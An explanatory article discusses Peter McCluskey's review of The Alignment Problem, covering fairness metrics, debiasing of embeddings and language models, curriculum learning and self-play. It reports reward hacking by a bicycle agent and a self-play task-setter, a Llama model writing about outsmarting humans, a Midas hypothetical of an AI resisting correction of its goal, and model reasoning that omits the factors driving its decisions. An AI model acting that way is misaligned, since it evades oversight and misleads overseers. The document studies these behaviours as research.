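# Peter McCluskey's review of Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem

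## The book, the reviewer and the verdict

*The Alignment Problem* is a 2020 book by Brian Christian, a writer on computer science, about machines that learn from data and why they so often learn something other than what their makers wanted. Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, reviewed it in a Bayesian Investor Blog post, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, on 15 April 2021. He was sceptical at first because Christian writes mostly about faults in existing AI systems, and he thought most writers with that interest miss how bad things could get once AI is smart enough to overpower people. He ended up respecting the book "much more than I expected to" and recommended it to almost anyone as "an excellent initial introduction to AI risks".

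The review is only about 1,000 words long. McCluskey explains that he found it hard to write much about competence, and that Christian is "too cautious to make many mistakes". He spends nearly half of the review on two things he thought Christian got wrong and puts most of his praise in a few sentences at the end, so the space he gave to each is a poor guide to his opinion of the book.

McCluskey is well read on AI but does not work on AI safety. He has reviewed books on AI and intelligence since 2005, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, on his Bayesian Investor Blog, subtitled "Ramblings of a somewhat libertarian stock market speculator". He wrote a master's thesis on neural networks in 1993 and, by his own account in Bayesian Investor Blog's *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), correctly predicted that they would form the foundation of AI. In Bayesian Investor Blog's *Human Compatible*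 (2020), a review of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book, he called himself a dilettante and referred readers to another reviewer who, "unlike me, is doing real AI safety research".

So McCluskey is partly guessing at what other people would think when he adds that Christian's research is good enough to "mostly satisfy experts". The guess has some support. Christian told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *#92*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that computer scientists had turned out to be some of his most enthusiastic readers. The web page for Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) includes warm praise from Russell. Neither is neutral evidence. Authors choose their own blurbs, and Russell is one of the researchers whose ideas Christian explains.

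More reviewers share McCluskey's view of the book's value to general readers. Publishers Weekly's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) recommended it to lay readers three months before it came out. Alexander Chestnut, an economics graduate, wrote in a review hosted by Hofstra University (2025) that the vast majority of Christian's evidence is anecdotal, but he thought it was enough to show the danger. For newcomers to the subject, McCluskey himself later preferred Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable*, which he called "by far the best introduction to AI risk" in a review of the same name (Bayesian Investor Blog, 2025).

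### Machine learning, rewards and alignment

Christian describes the subject of *The Alignment Problem* as "systems that learn from data without being explicitly programmed". In machine learning, the programmer writes a procedure for extracting rules from data, whereas in an ordinary program the programmer writes the rules.

Many of these systems are neural networks, an idea Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in the early 1940s. In their model, an artificial neuron adds up its inputs and, if the total passes a threshold, sends a signal to the next neurons. Modern networks stack such units in layers and use smoother functions than an on/off switch. The function cannot be a straight line, because layers of straight-line functions are equivalent to a single one, so the extra layers would add nothing. What a network does depends on the strength of the connections between its units. Christian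 gave Wiblin and Harris a rough figure of 60 million connections for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and 175 billion for GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that people were talking about when McCluskey wrote.

Training means adjusting those strengths. In *supervised learning*, the trainer supplies the right answers. For example, the network is given a picture and outputs "cat". A program compares this output with the correct label, then adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the label. The chain rule from calculus is enough to work out that direction. After enough examples, the network can label new pictures. In *unsupervised learning*, the system looks for patterns in raw data without labels.

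*Reinforcement learning* is harder. The system's actions change what it sees next, as a move in chess changes the position on the board. A *reward function*, a rule that gives the system points for outcomes, defines what training pushes it towards, but nobody tells it the right move. The points may arrive only after a long series of actions, so it can be hard to work out which actions earned them. One partial solution is to learn from changes in one's own forecasts. In Christian's example, a person forecasts on Monday that there is an 80% chance of rain on Friday, then lowers it to 60% on Tuesday. The second forecast is probably better, so the person can learn from the difference on Tuesday, without waiting for Friday.

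*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people want, not just what they specified or what its data happened to reward. Grabb (2024), in *The Alignment Problem*, quotes as the book's definition a passage about the need for models that "capture our norms and values" and "understand what we mean or intend". Christian says Russell coined the term for this problem in 2014 and borrowed it from economics, where people in the 1980s were asking how to align the incentives of the two parties to a contract.

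### What the book covers

Christian began full-time work on the book in 2016. Bostrom's book had already warned about AI in the long run, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* had warned about unfair algorithms in the present. Christian wanted to write about what researchers were doing in response. He also suspected that the two worries were one project. A parole score with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion can both fail to do what people want, and he thought the technical problems were probably closely related. About half of the people he suggested this to disagreed. His suspicion explains the book's attention to present-day faults, which first put McCluskey off. If Christian is right, those faults are a reasonable place to start on the larger danger.

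The book has three parts of three chapters each.

**Prophecy** is about systems that make predictions. Its chapters cover unrepresentative or biased training data, fairness in tools such as the risk scores that courts use, and transparency, meaning whether anyone can tell how a system reached its answer. Its best story is about a neural network that Rich Caruana built to predict which pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh hospitals were at risk. The network was the most accurate of the models tested. But in the data, patients with asthma did better than average. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in a pneumonia patient that they sent these people almost straight to intensive care, and that care was why they did better. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied those patients the treatment that produced it. In Christian's telling, the researchers noticed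 the pattern only because a simpler model, trained on the same data, contained it as a readable rule. Caruana realised that his network must have learned the same rule in a form nobody could read, and argued against using the network on patients.

**Agency** covers reinforcement learning: how rewards work in animals and machines, how to break a hard task into steps that each earn a reward, and how to build in curiosity for when rewards are scarce. In the 1990s, a group of Danish researchers tried to train a program to ride a virtual bicycle to a destination. Rewarding only arrival would have been useless because a beginner never arrives, so they added points for progress towards the goal. When they came back after a long weekend, the program was riding in circles as fast as it could.

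Suppose a bicycle rider earns a point for each metre towards a distant goal and loses nothing for each metre away. Riding round a circle ten metres across then earns ten points a lap, indefinitely, because the rider gets ten metres closer and then ten metres further away. If the rider also loses a point for each metre away, a lap earns zero. Christian draws the general lesson that one should reward the state of the world (where the bicycle is) and not the action (riding forwards). This fixes the loophole, but he compares designing rewards in general to whack-a-mole, and says that researchers such as Russell have come to think people should stop writing reward functions by hand.

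**Normativity**, the last part, covers what to do instead. One option is imitation. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer using examples of his own driving. Its input was an image of the road, about 30 by 30 pixels, and it ran on a computer with a tenth of the processing power of the first Apple Watch. It steered for two hours along the highway between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie without Pomerleau needing to take over, though it did not work the pedals or change lanes.

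If a machine that learns to drive by imitating a human drifts even slightly, it soon sees the road from an angle at which the human never drove. It has no example of how to recover, so its next error is larger. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon, later found that switching control at random between the human and the machine during training remedies this, because the human corrects the machine's errors and the machine learns from those corrections too.

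### What the review covers and what it leaves out

McCluskey's review has an untitled opening and three sections with headings. The opening is about tone and whether Christian thinks AI is a serious threat to humanity. In "Is Alignment Hard?", McCluskey mostly agrees with the book. He starts with a thermostat that failed because it measured the temperature in the wrong place, then turns to conflicting ideas of fairness and to gender stereotypes in what machines learn about words. In "Weak Parts of the Book", he objects to Christian's emphasis on a good curriculum for training AI and to a proposed regulation that would let users see and change a system's model of their preferences. The last section is a three-paragraph conclusion.

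McCluskey's review leaves out most of the book. He does not discuss the chapters on transparency, curiosity, imitation, inferring goals from behaviour or machine uncertainty, and he touches on rewards only in the passage about curricula. He also omits Christian's examples of the pneumonia patients, the bicycle and the self-steering car.

The largest gap is the entire third part, where Christian discusses possible solutions. The inference chapter explains *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system watches what a person does and works out what reward function the person seems to be following. The system can then help with a goal that nobody managed to write down. The method assumes that people know what they want and act sensibly to get it. Chestnut picks out Christian's counterexample of an addict, whom such a system would supply with more of the drug.

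The uncertainty chapter is about systems that can recognise when they do not know what to do. Christian explained a related idea to Wiblin and Harris, in which a system treats even an explicit reward function only as evidence of what its designer wanted, and stops to ask when it meets a situation the designer probably never considered. This is difficult to get right. If a driver reaching for a drink knocks the autopilot's off switch with an elbow, the car should probably stay on autopilot, but people also fear AI that overrules its users.

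McCluskey's review on Bayesian Investor Blog makes the book sound like an account of why alignment is difficult, with a couple of doubtful recommendations. But Christian meant it to be about "what comes after we've broken the glass and pulled the red handle".

McCluskey gives no reason for the selection. He may already have said what he wanted to elsewhere. He published "Neural Networks are rather Transparent" in 2017, and his review of *Human Compatible*, fifteen months before this one, covered much of the same material as Christian's last two chapters. In that book, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out unsure what those are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. In his review of the book, McCluskey called inverse reinforcement learning "a fairly significant advance". He was less enthusiastic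 about uncertainty, which he expected to add complexity to the AI of the day without any clear benefit, and he gave Russell's rules roughly a 5% or 10% chance of turning out to be a good answer to the dangers of AI.

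## Fairness and stereotypes as evidence that alignment is hard

The simplest misaligned system in Christian's book is a thermostat. A study guide from SuperSummary recounts how he spent Christmas Eve at his father's house and woke up sweating, because the thermostat was in another room, open to the colder air of the house. The system may have been working properly, keeping the heating on until the air around the sensor was warm enough, but by then the bedroom was far too hot. Christian wanted a comfortable bedroom, and the system was controlling the temperature around the thermostat instead.

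In his review on Bayesian Investor Blog, McCluskey takes this as a sign that Christian sees alignment as mostly an old problem that is becoming more important. The kind of mistake that ruins someone's sleep when a thermostat is badly placed can take away a person's freedom when it happens in a court. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but nobody can observe that directly, so the makers of risk scores use rearrest or reconviction instead. That is a poor substitute if police arrest one group more readily than another. A LessWrong post, *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, gives the example of marijuana, which Black and white Americans report using at similar rates, although police arrest Black people for it much more often.

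### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every sense

Better measurement would not be enough, because people also disagree about what they want. McCluskey calls this the broader problem. He says that people who try to turn fairness into criteria precise enough for software find that their intuitions conflict, and for evidence he links to a theorem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered procedures that give each person a probability of, say, reoffending. They set out three conditions that people have proposed as versions of fairness between two groups:

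- *Calibration within groups.* Of the people in each group who get a score of 0.6, 60% really do reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the negative class.* People who will not reoffend get the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class.* People who will reoffend get the same average score in both groups.

All three sound reasonable, but no procedure can meet them all unless the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who actually reoffend) or the procedure predicts perfectly.

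Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the only scores are 0.6 and 0.1. The high score goes to 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People scored 0.6 | 80, of whom 48 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| People scored 0.1 | 20, of whom 2 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Average score of those who will not reoffend | 0.42 | 0.15 |
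| Average score of those who will reoffend | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group. Yet among people who will never reoffend, the average score is almost three times as high in the first group as in the second.

Better scores can't fix this unless they predict perfectly. Let x be the average score of people who will not reoffend and y the average score of people who will. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of people in it who reoffend, so the first group gives 50x + 50y = 50 and the second gives 80x + 20y = 20. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the scores predict exactly who will reoffend. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and there would be many solutions.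 One is to give everybody the same score, which is fair in all three senses but doesn't distinguish people who will reoffend from people who won't.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three fairness conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

This mathematics was behind a real dispute over a risk tool called COMPAS. Julia Angwin and colleagues reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and wrongly labelled white defendants low-risk more often than Black ones. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, and both claims could be true.

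Each kind of fairness has a decent case. If scores are not calibrated, a judge who knows this has a reason to treat a 0.6 from one group differently from a 0.6 from the other, which defeats the purpose of the score. If scores are not balanced, people in one group get higher scores than their counterparts in the other without having done anything to deserve them. Giving up calibration makes it possible to have both kinds of balance. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation.

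The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges, so it is not evidence that machines are hard to control. It does support McCluskey's narrower point that a programmer who could make a machine do exactly what people want would still have to decide which people to satisfy and which of their wants to act on.

### How to take gender out of a word

McCluskey's next example is that any system trained on a wide range of text will learn the stereotype that doctors are male and nurses are female. He writes that it is hard to use such a system without helping to perpetuate the stereotype.

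The simplest such systems are word embeddings, which represent each word's meaning as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, and simple arithmetic on the lists can solve analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a list whose nearest word is "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News articles. In that embedding, subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gave "homemaker".

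They removed the stereotypes in three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word from the other. If gender were the only difference within each pair, all ten results would point the same way. They don't quite, partly because words have other uses (one can "man" a station), so Bolukbasi and colleagues used the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten.
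2. Subtract each neutral word's component along that direction. Imagine an embedding with only two numbers per word, the first for gender and the second for everything else. If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), this step turns it into (0, 0.8) and then stretches it to (0, 1), so that it is as long as every other word. In the real embedding the gender direction, g, is a mixture of all 300 numbers. The step replaces each word w with w − (w·g)g before stretching it, where w·g is how far the word points along g.
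3. Equalise the paired words. "Babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the second step does not fully cure this, because the two grandparents differ in more than the gender direction. So the procedure gives both words the same average value for everything outside that direction, and places them at equal distances on either side of its midpoint. "Babysit" is then exactly as close to one as to the other.

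By their measure, the procedure worked. They had the embedding generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten people to judge each one. At least half of the judges saw a stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the procedure and in 6% after it. "He is to doctor as she is to" now produced "physician" instead of "nurse", while reasonable pairs such as ovarian and prostate cancer remained. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

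McCluskey thought Christian explained this well enough that he could mostly have implemented it himself, at least for a simple system.

### Who decides what is neutral

He was less happy with the results, which he called messy. After the procedure, "grandmothered in" was as appropriate as "grandfathered in". The third step makes the two words interchangeable, so it has to remove the legal sense that "grandfather" has and "grandmother" lacks.

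Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this and used nearly the same example, grandfathering a regulation. They offered a softer version of the procedure, with an adjustable setting for how much of the original embedding to keep, but it removed less of the bias. Leaving "grandmother" and "grandfather" off the list of pairs to equalise would preserve the legal usage, but "babysit" would stay closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". With either option, someone has to decide whether preserving the legal usage or removing the bias matters more.

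The second step also requires deciding which words are neutral. McCluskey quotes a passage on "rabbi", whose gender depends on whether the denomination is, say, Orthodox or Reform. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words like "man" and "daughter", reviewed the results by hand, and kept 218 words as gendered by definition. They admit that the choice was partly subjective, and give "beard", "estrogen" and "rabbi" as examples of words with exceptions. Their final list of gendered words includes "beard" and "estrogen" but not "rabbi", so their procedure would treat "rabbi" as gender-neutral, which fits Reform Judaism better than Orthodox Judaism.

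McCluskey concludes that this is nothing like the neutral point of view Wikipedia hopes for, and that "we're stuck trying to choose which viewpoint to favor". The history of that list supports his conclusion. But that isn't a reason to leave the embedding alone, since doing so is also a choice. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine ranking the web pages of two computer science students, identical except for the names John and Mary. An unedited embedding puts "John" closer to computer science, so John's page ranks higher. The association may accurately reflect who works in the field, but the searcher learns nothing from it about these two students.

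### Whether the bias is harder to find in other systems

All this was for a system that only learns what words mean. McCluskey guesses that in a system with different goals, the relevant knowledge will probably be "spread out in ways that are harder to find".

The bias was already spread out in the simple system. Two years before McCluskey's review, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original embedding, half male and half female, and used a program to sort the debiased versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original genders 92.5% of the time, down from 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it identified the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist",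 "caregiver" and "teacher", because the procedure had moved these words together, leaving their relative positions largely unchanged. The classifier's accuracy was even higher, at 96.5%, for a second debiasing method, which trained an embedding from scratch to keep gender in a single number.

Modern language models are a better test of the guess. Race and gender have turned out to be easier to find in these models than McCluskey expected, but edits that remove their influence in one setting don't always work in another.

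The best evidence against him comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had language models decide whether to interview job candidates, using résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With a minimal prompt, the models showed almost no bias. Then they added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, gaps in interview rates reached up to 12%, including in leading commercial models.

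The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, which is hard to explain if models simply absorb old stereotypes and repeat them. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity-friendly language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it.

Their remedy closely resembles the 2016 procedure. They ran each model on texts that signalled one group or the other, averaged its internal activity for each group, and took the difference as the direction for race or gender. While the model processed a résumé, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, at every layer of the network. This cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. The directions came from artificial examples but also worked on real résumés, even when the only clue to race was membership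 of the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or of Georgetown or Emory. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

So a single direction per trait in each layer was enough, which means the knowledge was not hard to find. But the method needs access to a model's internals, and Karvonen and Marks applied it only to models with public weights. They also aimed to equalise decisions rather than erase every association, so someone who repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests on the edited models might well still recover gender.

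Other attempts have worked less well. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models made-up university and job applications. One of them, Google's Gemma 2B, admitted 26% more white than Black applicants. Its bias in hiring more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and some stronger wordings made it reject everybody. Nguyen and Tan then searched for the part of the network's activity that represented race. The best results came from a region of 500 dimensions out of 2,048, which fits the description "spread out" fairly well. Averaging across races within that region reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. The region found for admissions also helped with hiring, but rewording the admissions prompt could make the fix fail.

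*Breaking Down Bias* (2025) reports a similar result for pruning, which means deleting the neurons that contribute most to a bias. Pruning brought racial bias close to zero in the context used to choose the neurons. However, pruning neurons chosen for financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%. A model can apparently hold racial bias partly in separate pieces for separate subjects, which is the clearest support for McCluskey's guess.

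Finding a trait in a model can also be much easier than doing anything useful with it. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, to find a feature linked to Black patients in Google's Gemma 2 models. Turning this feature up could produce stigmatising associations, but using it to reduce bias may help only marginally on realistic medical tasks.

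Christian quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt as saying that "fairness through blindness doesn't work", meaning that making a model ignore race does not make it fair. Later results mostly agree. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), the training meant to make a model behave well nearly eliminated openly racist answers but worsened its word associations. Given negative words to pair with "black" or "white", an unbiased model would pick each half the time. The original model picked "black" 64.1% of the time and the trained one 91.4%, apparently because it interpreted the words as colours, so the training against racial bias did not take effect. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers when they were told to ignore race and gender with their answers when that information was absent. The instruction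 mostly reduced the biases, but it moved the answers further from those the models gave without the information.

Retraining may do better. *Acmite* (2026) is a method that penalises a model during training when stereotypes influence its predictions. It reduced gender bias on six benchmarks in three families of models, with little loss of general ability.

All of these researchers knew which trait they were looking for. McCluskey's guess is more plausible for biases nobody has named, and a model's stated reasons don't help much in finding them. Karvonen and Marks checked 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and neither appeared in its written reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a more systematic search, in hiring, lending and university admissions. The method reports a hidden bias when a concept changes the model's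 decisions by more than chance would explain but rarely appears in the model's reasoning. This can catch biases that a reader of that reasoning would miss, but only for the concepts tested.

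## Two objections: training curricula and user control of preference models

As part of his case for a good curriculum, Christian describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues set out to teach a pigeon to bowl. They built a miniature alley with a wooden ball and toy pins, and waited to feed the bird as soon as it swiped at the ball, but it never did. They then rewarded anything faintly like a swipe, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was bouncing the ball off the walls of the box.

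Machines get stuck in the same way. Christian told Wiblin and Harris about a DeepMind program from 2015 that learned to play some 60 Atari games, most of them at a superhuman level, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In that game the player must climb ladders, jump a chasm, swing on a rope and dodge an enemy to reach a key worth the first 100 points. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. DeepMind later gave its program extra points for seeing images it hadn't seen before, and it could then play most of the game. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, concluded from Chapter 5 that rewards alone often achieve almost nothing, and that a competent system mainly needs good intermediate rewards or a good curriculum.

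McCluskey thought this was "not quite right", because the word "curriculum" covers two things. One is the order of the training material, usually from simple to complex. He suspected that careful ordering is "mostly a crutch to make up for using weak systems", and predicted that its benefits would become insignificant as developers used more compute. The other is the series of goals that a system earns rewards for reaching. He agreed that these goals matter, but denied that choosing them takes a wise teacher.

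Both examples above are about goals, since Skinner changed what earned food and DeepMind changed what earned points. So McCluskey disputed less of Christian's case than his heading, "Weak Parts of the Book", suggests.

He had long doubted the value of ordering. In *Probably Approximately Correct* (2016), his review of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's book of the same name, he rejected the idea that AI researchers should put much thought into how they present teaching materials, as schools do. He wrote that children develop much of their intelligence before school age with little guidance on what to learn first, and that unschooled children seem to choose their own curriculum. He thought a better curriculum was even less worthwhile in AI, where progress seemed to be coming from better use of unsupervised learning. He was right about that, since language models like GPT-3 learn mostly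 from raw text. But the 2016 review doesn't discuss goals. McCluskey drew that distinction only after reading Christian, whose examples he found good enough to show him where he agreed and disagreed.

### Does the order of the material matter?

For language models learning from raw text, the best evidence mostly supports McCluskey. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (fragments of words). They changed only the order of the text, either shuffling it or sorting it by a measure such as the age at which people usually learn the words. Sorting by variety of verbs raised accuracy on one kind of grammatical question by about nine percentage points on average. The gains were largest in models of up to 70 million parameters, and there were none at 410 million. Sorting also made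 training steadier in small models, but this advantage shrank as the models got larger.

Developers can spend compute on a larger model or on longer training, and sorting the text helped less with larger models but more with longer training. After 10 to 60 billion tokens, the different orders gave similar results. By 300 billion, the small models trained on shuffled text had begun to get worse and showed signs of saturation, which sorting largely prevented. McCluskey's prediction therefore fits the results for larger models but not those for longer training. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. For example, sorting by word frequency moved a lot of computer code to the start.

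Other orderings may do better. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that starting with a curriculum can make training more efficient, though its main runs used models of at most 1 billion parameters and far less text.

Developers of large models now often order training data differently, saving special data such as high-quality text, recent text, mathematics or code for the end, according to *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025). *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs that varied whether the last 10% of training contained more curated data and how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) fell over time. Curated data gave the best result when the learning rate stayed constant and then dropped during that last stretch. When the rate declined gradually throughout, the same data made the model slightly worse, perhaps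 because the adjustments had become too small for it to adapt. This practice doesn't refute McCluskey's prediction, which was about going from simple to complex, but it does show that order can still matter with a lot of compute.

Difficulty is likelier to matter in reinforcement learning. In one common method, a model attempts the same problem several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of a group with at least one success and one failure as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance of success on each attempt and G is the number of attempts. Some values of that formula:

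| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |

In groups of eight attempts, a problem the model solves half the time is nearly always useful, while one it solves 1% of the time is wasted in twelve groups out of thirteen. McCluskey's word "crutch" is partly right, because more attempts can make up for badly chosen problems, but it takes 256 attempts to make the 1% problem as useful as the 50% problem is with about five. A stronger model would also help by solving the same problem more often, but developers tend to give stronger models harder problems, so more compute may never eliminate the 1% problems.

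Experiments have given mixed results on whether ordering helps in practice. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic problems and on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They found no consistent benefit from ordering the problems from easy to hard. On arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, for example, one small model scored 3% before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard. The models were small enough that McCluskey might have expected ordering to help.

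Ordering may have made no difference because few of the problems were too hard for the model to ever solve. That model could already solve 39% of the hardest problems of this type in its training set, so a group of eight attempts would have included both successes and failures 98% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordering also made no difference on another type of arithmetic problem, where the model initially solved only 4% of the hardest training examples. Random order also includes easy problems, and the model may learn enough from those to start solving the hard ones.

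Nvidia found the opposite with one of its open models. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), random sampling biased the model towards easier tasks and kept it from learning harder ones, whereas gradually increasing the difficulty gave stable progress across subjects. When progress stalled, the developers remeasured the difficulty of every task and built a new curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also supports using a curriculum, which raised the share of problems that models could solve at least once in 256 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning had mixed effects on that share, sometimes lowering it.

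In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), however, training an 8-billion-parameter model only on hard problems (those it solved sometimes, but less than half the time) worked better than going from easy to hard. The developers attributed this to the model's small size and thought that larger models might benefit more from a curriculum. Mordig and colleagues also raise the possibility that benefits appear only at larger scales. Both suggestions are the opposite of McCluskey's prediction, and none of these experiments settles the question. For now, he looks mostly right about learning from raw text and premature about reinforcement learning, where at least one major developer still finds curricula useful.

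### Whether the goals need a wise teacher

McCluskey's argument against the wise teacher rests on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He says it faced dumb opponents first and harder ones later, as a natural result of playing against itself. The example fits AlphaGo Zero better, because the original AlphaGo also learned from human games, but his point still holds. *SPADE* (2026) traces self-play back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, and describes how AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with no human data.

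Unlike Go, most of what people want from AI doesn't come with rules and a clear winner. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same effect in programming. One language model both set the tasks and solved them. Each task involved a short program. The model had to predict the program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from example inputs and outputs. Software ran the code to check that each task was valid and each answer correct.

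The model earned nothing for setting a task that it always solved or never solved. Otherwise its reward was one minus its success rate. With eight attempts, a task it solved once would earn 0.875 and one it solved four times would earn 0.5. The reward therefore favored tasks near the limit of the model's ability, and that limit moved as the model improved.

Starting from a single trivial program, a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained about ten points on average across tests of coding and mathematics. It beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, although the models it was compared with had trained on thousands of problems selected by people. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only to solve tasks and not to set them, its average fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4, so setting useful tasks did not take much skill or training.

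But people still made important choices. They picked the three types of task, built the checker and wrote the formula for rewarding a good task. Using only one of the three types lowered the average to 43.3, a larger drop than leaving the task-setter untrained.

The checker matters most in this kind of self-play. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compared seven versions and found that removing the check on which tasks enter training led to irreversible collapse, however the rewards were designed. Giving the task-setter access to the true answers sped up the collapse when the solver's reward did not depend on those answers. Self-play can also stall, as R-Zero, another system in which one copy of a model sets problems for a second, did after a few rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research attributing such plateaus to a problem-setter that games its reward, much as the Danish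 bicycle did. McCluskey was right that a curriculum can emerge without a wise teacher, but outside games someone has to build a strict checker.

Success at setting and solving tasks also doesn't make a system's aims good. A Llama model in the Absolute Zero experiments wrote during training that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

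### How to specify a goal

The review barely discusses how to choose the right goal. McCluskey had written more about that in his review of Russell's *Human Compatible* on Bayesian Investor Blog. He wrote that researchers knew how to give an AI an objective by supplying many examples of correct results or by rewarding something easy to measure, but that it was unclear how to encode an objective that depended on concepts like "human" or "preference" before the AI had learned a great deal.

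His example was King Midas. A naive AI might predict that Midas would be happier if everything he touched turned to gold. If that prediction became its objective, the AI would resist learning that the king regretted his wish, because that knowledge might stop it from making more gold. McCluskey wondered whether developers could start an AI on an easier objective and switch once it understood the relevant concepts, and how they would know when to switch. Such a curriculum of goals would be hard to leave to self-play.

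Developers of language models have since done something similar. They first train a model to predict text, which teaches it many human concepts, and then train it to behave as they want. In January 2025, McCluskey wrote on Bayesian Investor Blog that five years earlier he had been pretty concerned that AIs would need something like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics before they could understand them. (The first of these fictional laws forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm.) He thought AIs now understood the laws better than 90% of people do, and that developers could still at least partly change the AIs' goals.

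This answers much of his worry about encoding concepts, but understanding a goal is different from adopting it. He still had some doubts about how thoroughly training could make a text predictor obey Asimov's laws, and about whether AI companies would care enough to resolve conflicts between the laws and its other goals. The laws might also be the wrong goal. He expected the first law, if taken seriously, to divert most of the world's resources from things like beer and skiing to things like curing cancer. Asimov ranked avoiding harm above obeying orders, and McCluskey would reverse that ranking.

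### Letting users see and change the model

McCluskey also objects to the regulation on preference models. Christian's example of someone who would benefit is a recovering alcoholic who doesn't want to see adverts for alcohol. The problem is that the system may correctly predict that this person is likely to respond to them.

McCluskey himself wanted Facebook to stop showing him products containing eggs that weren't labelled as pasture-raised, and he would have bought more food through its adverts if it had. But Facebook gave him no useful way to express this preference. He blamed this partly on an overly simple interface and partly on the complexity of the patterns Facebook uses, which he doubted he could understand with reasonable effort. He thought a general right to see and change the model would force Facebook to "dumb down their system further". He was unsure such a right would help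 the alcoholic, though he thought a rule aimed at that need would. He also thought more sophisticated AI would solve many such problems better than regulation.

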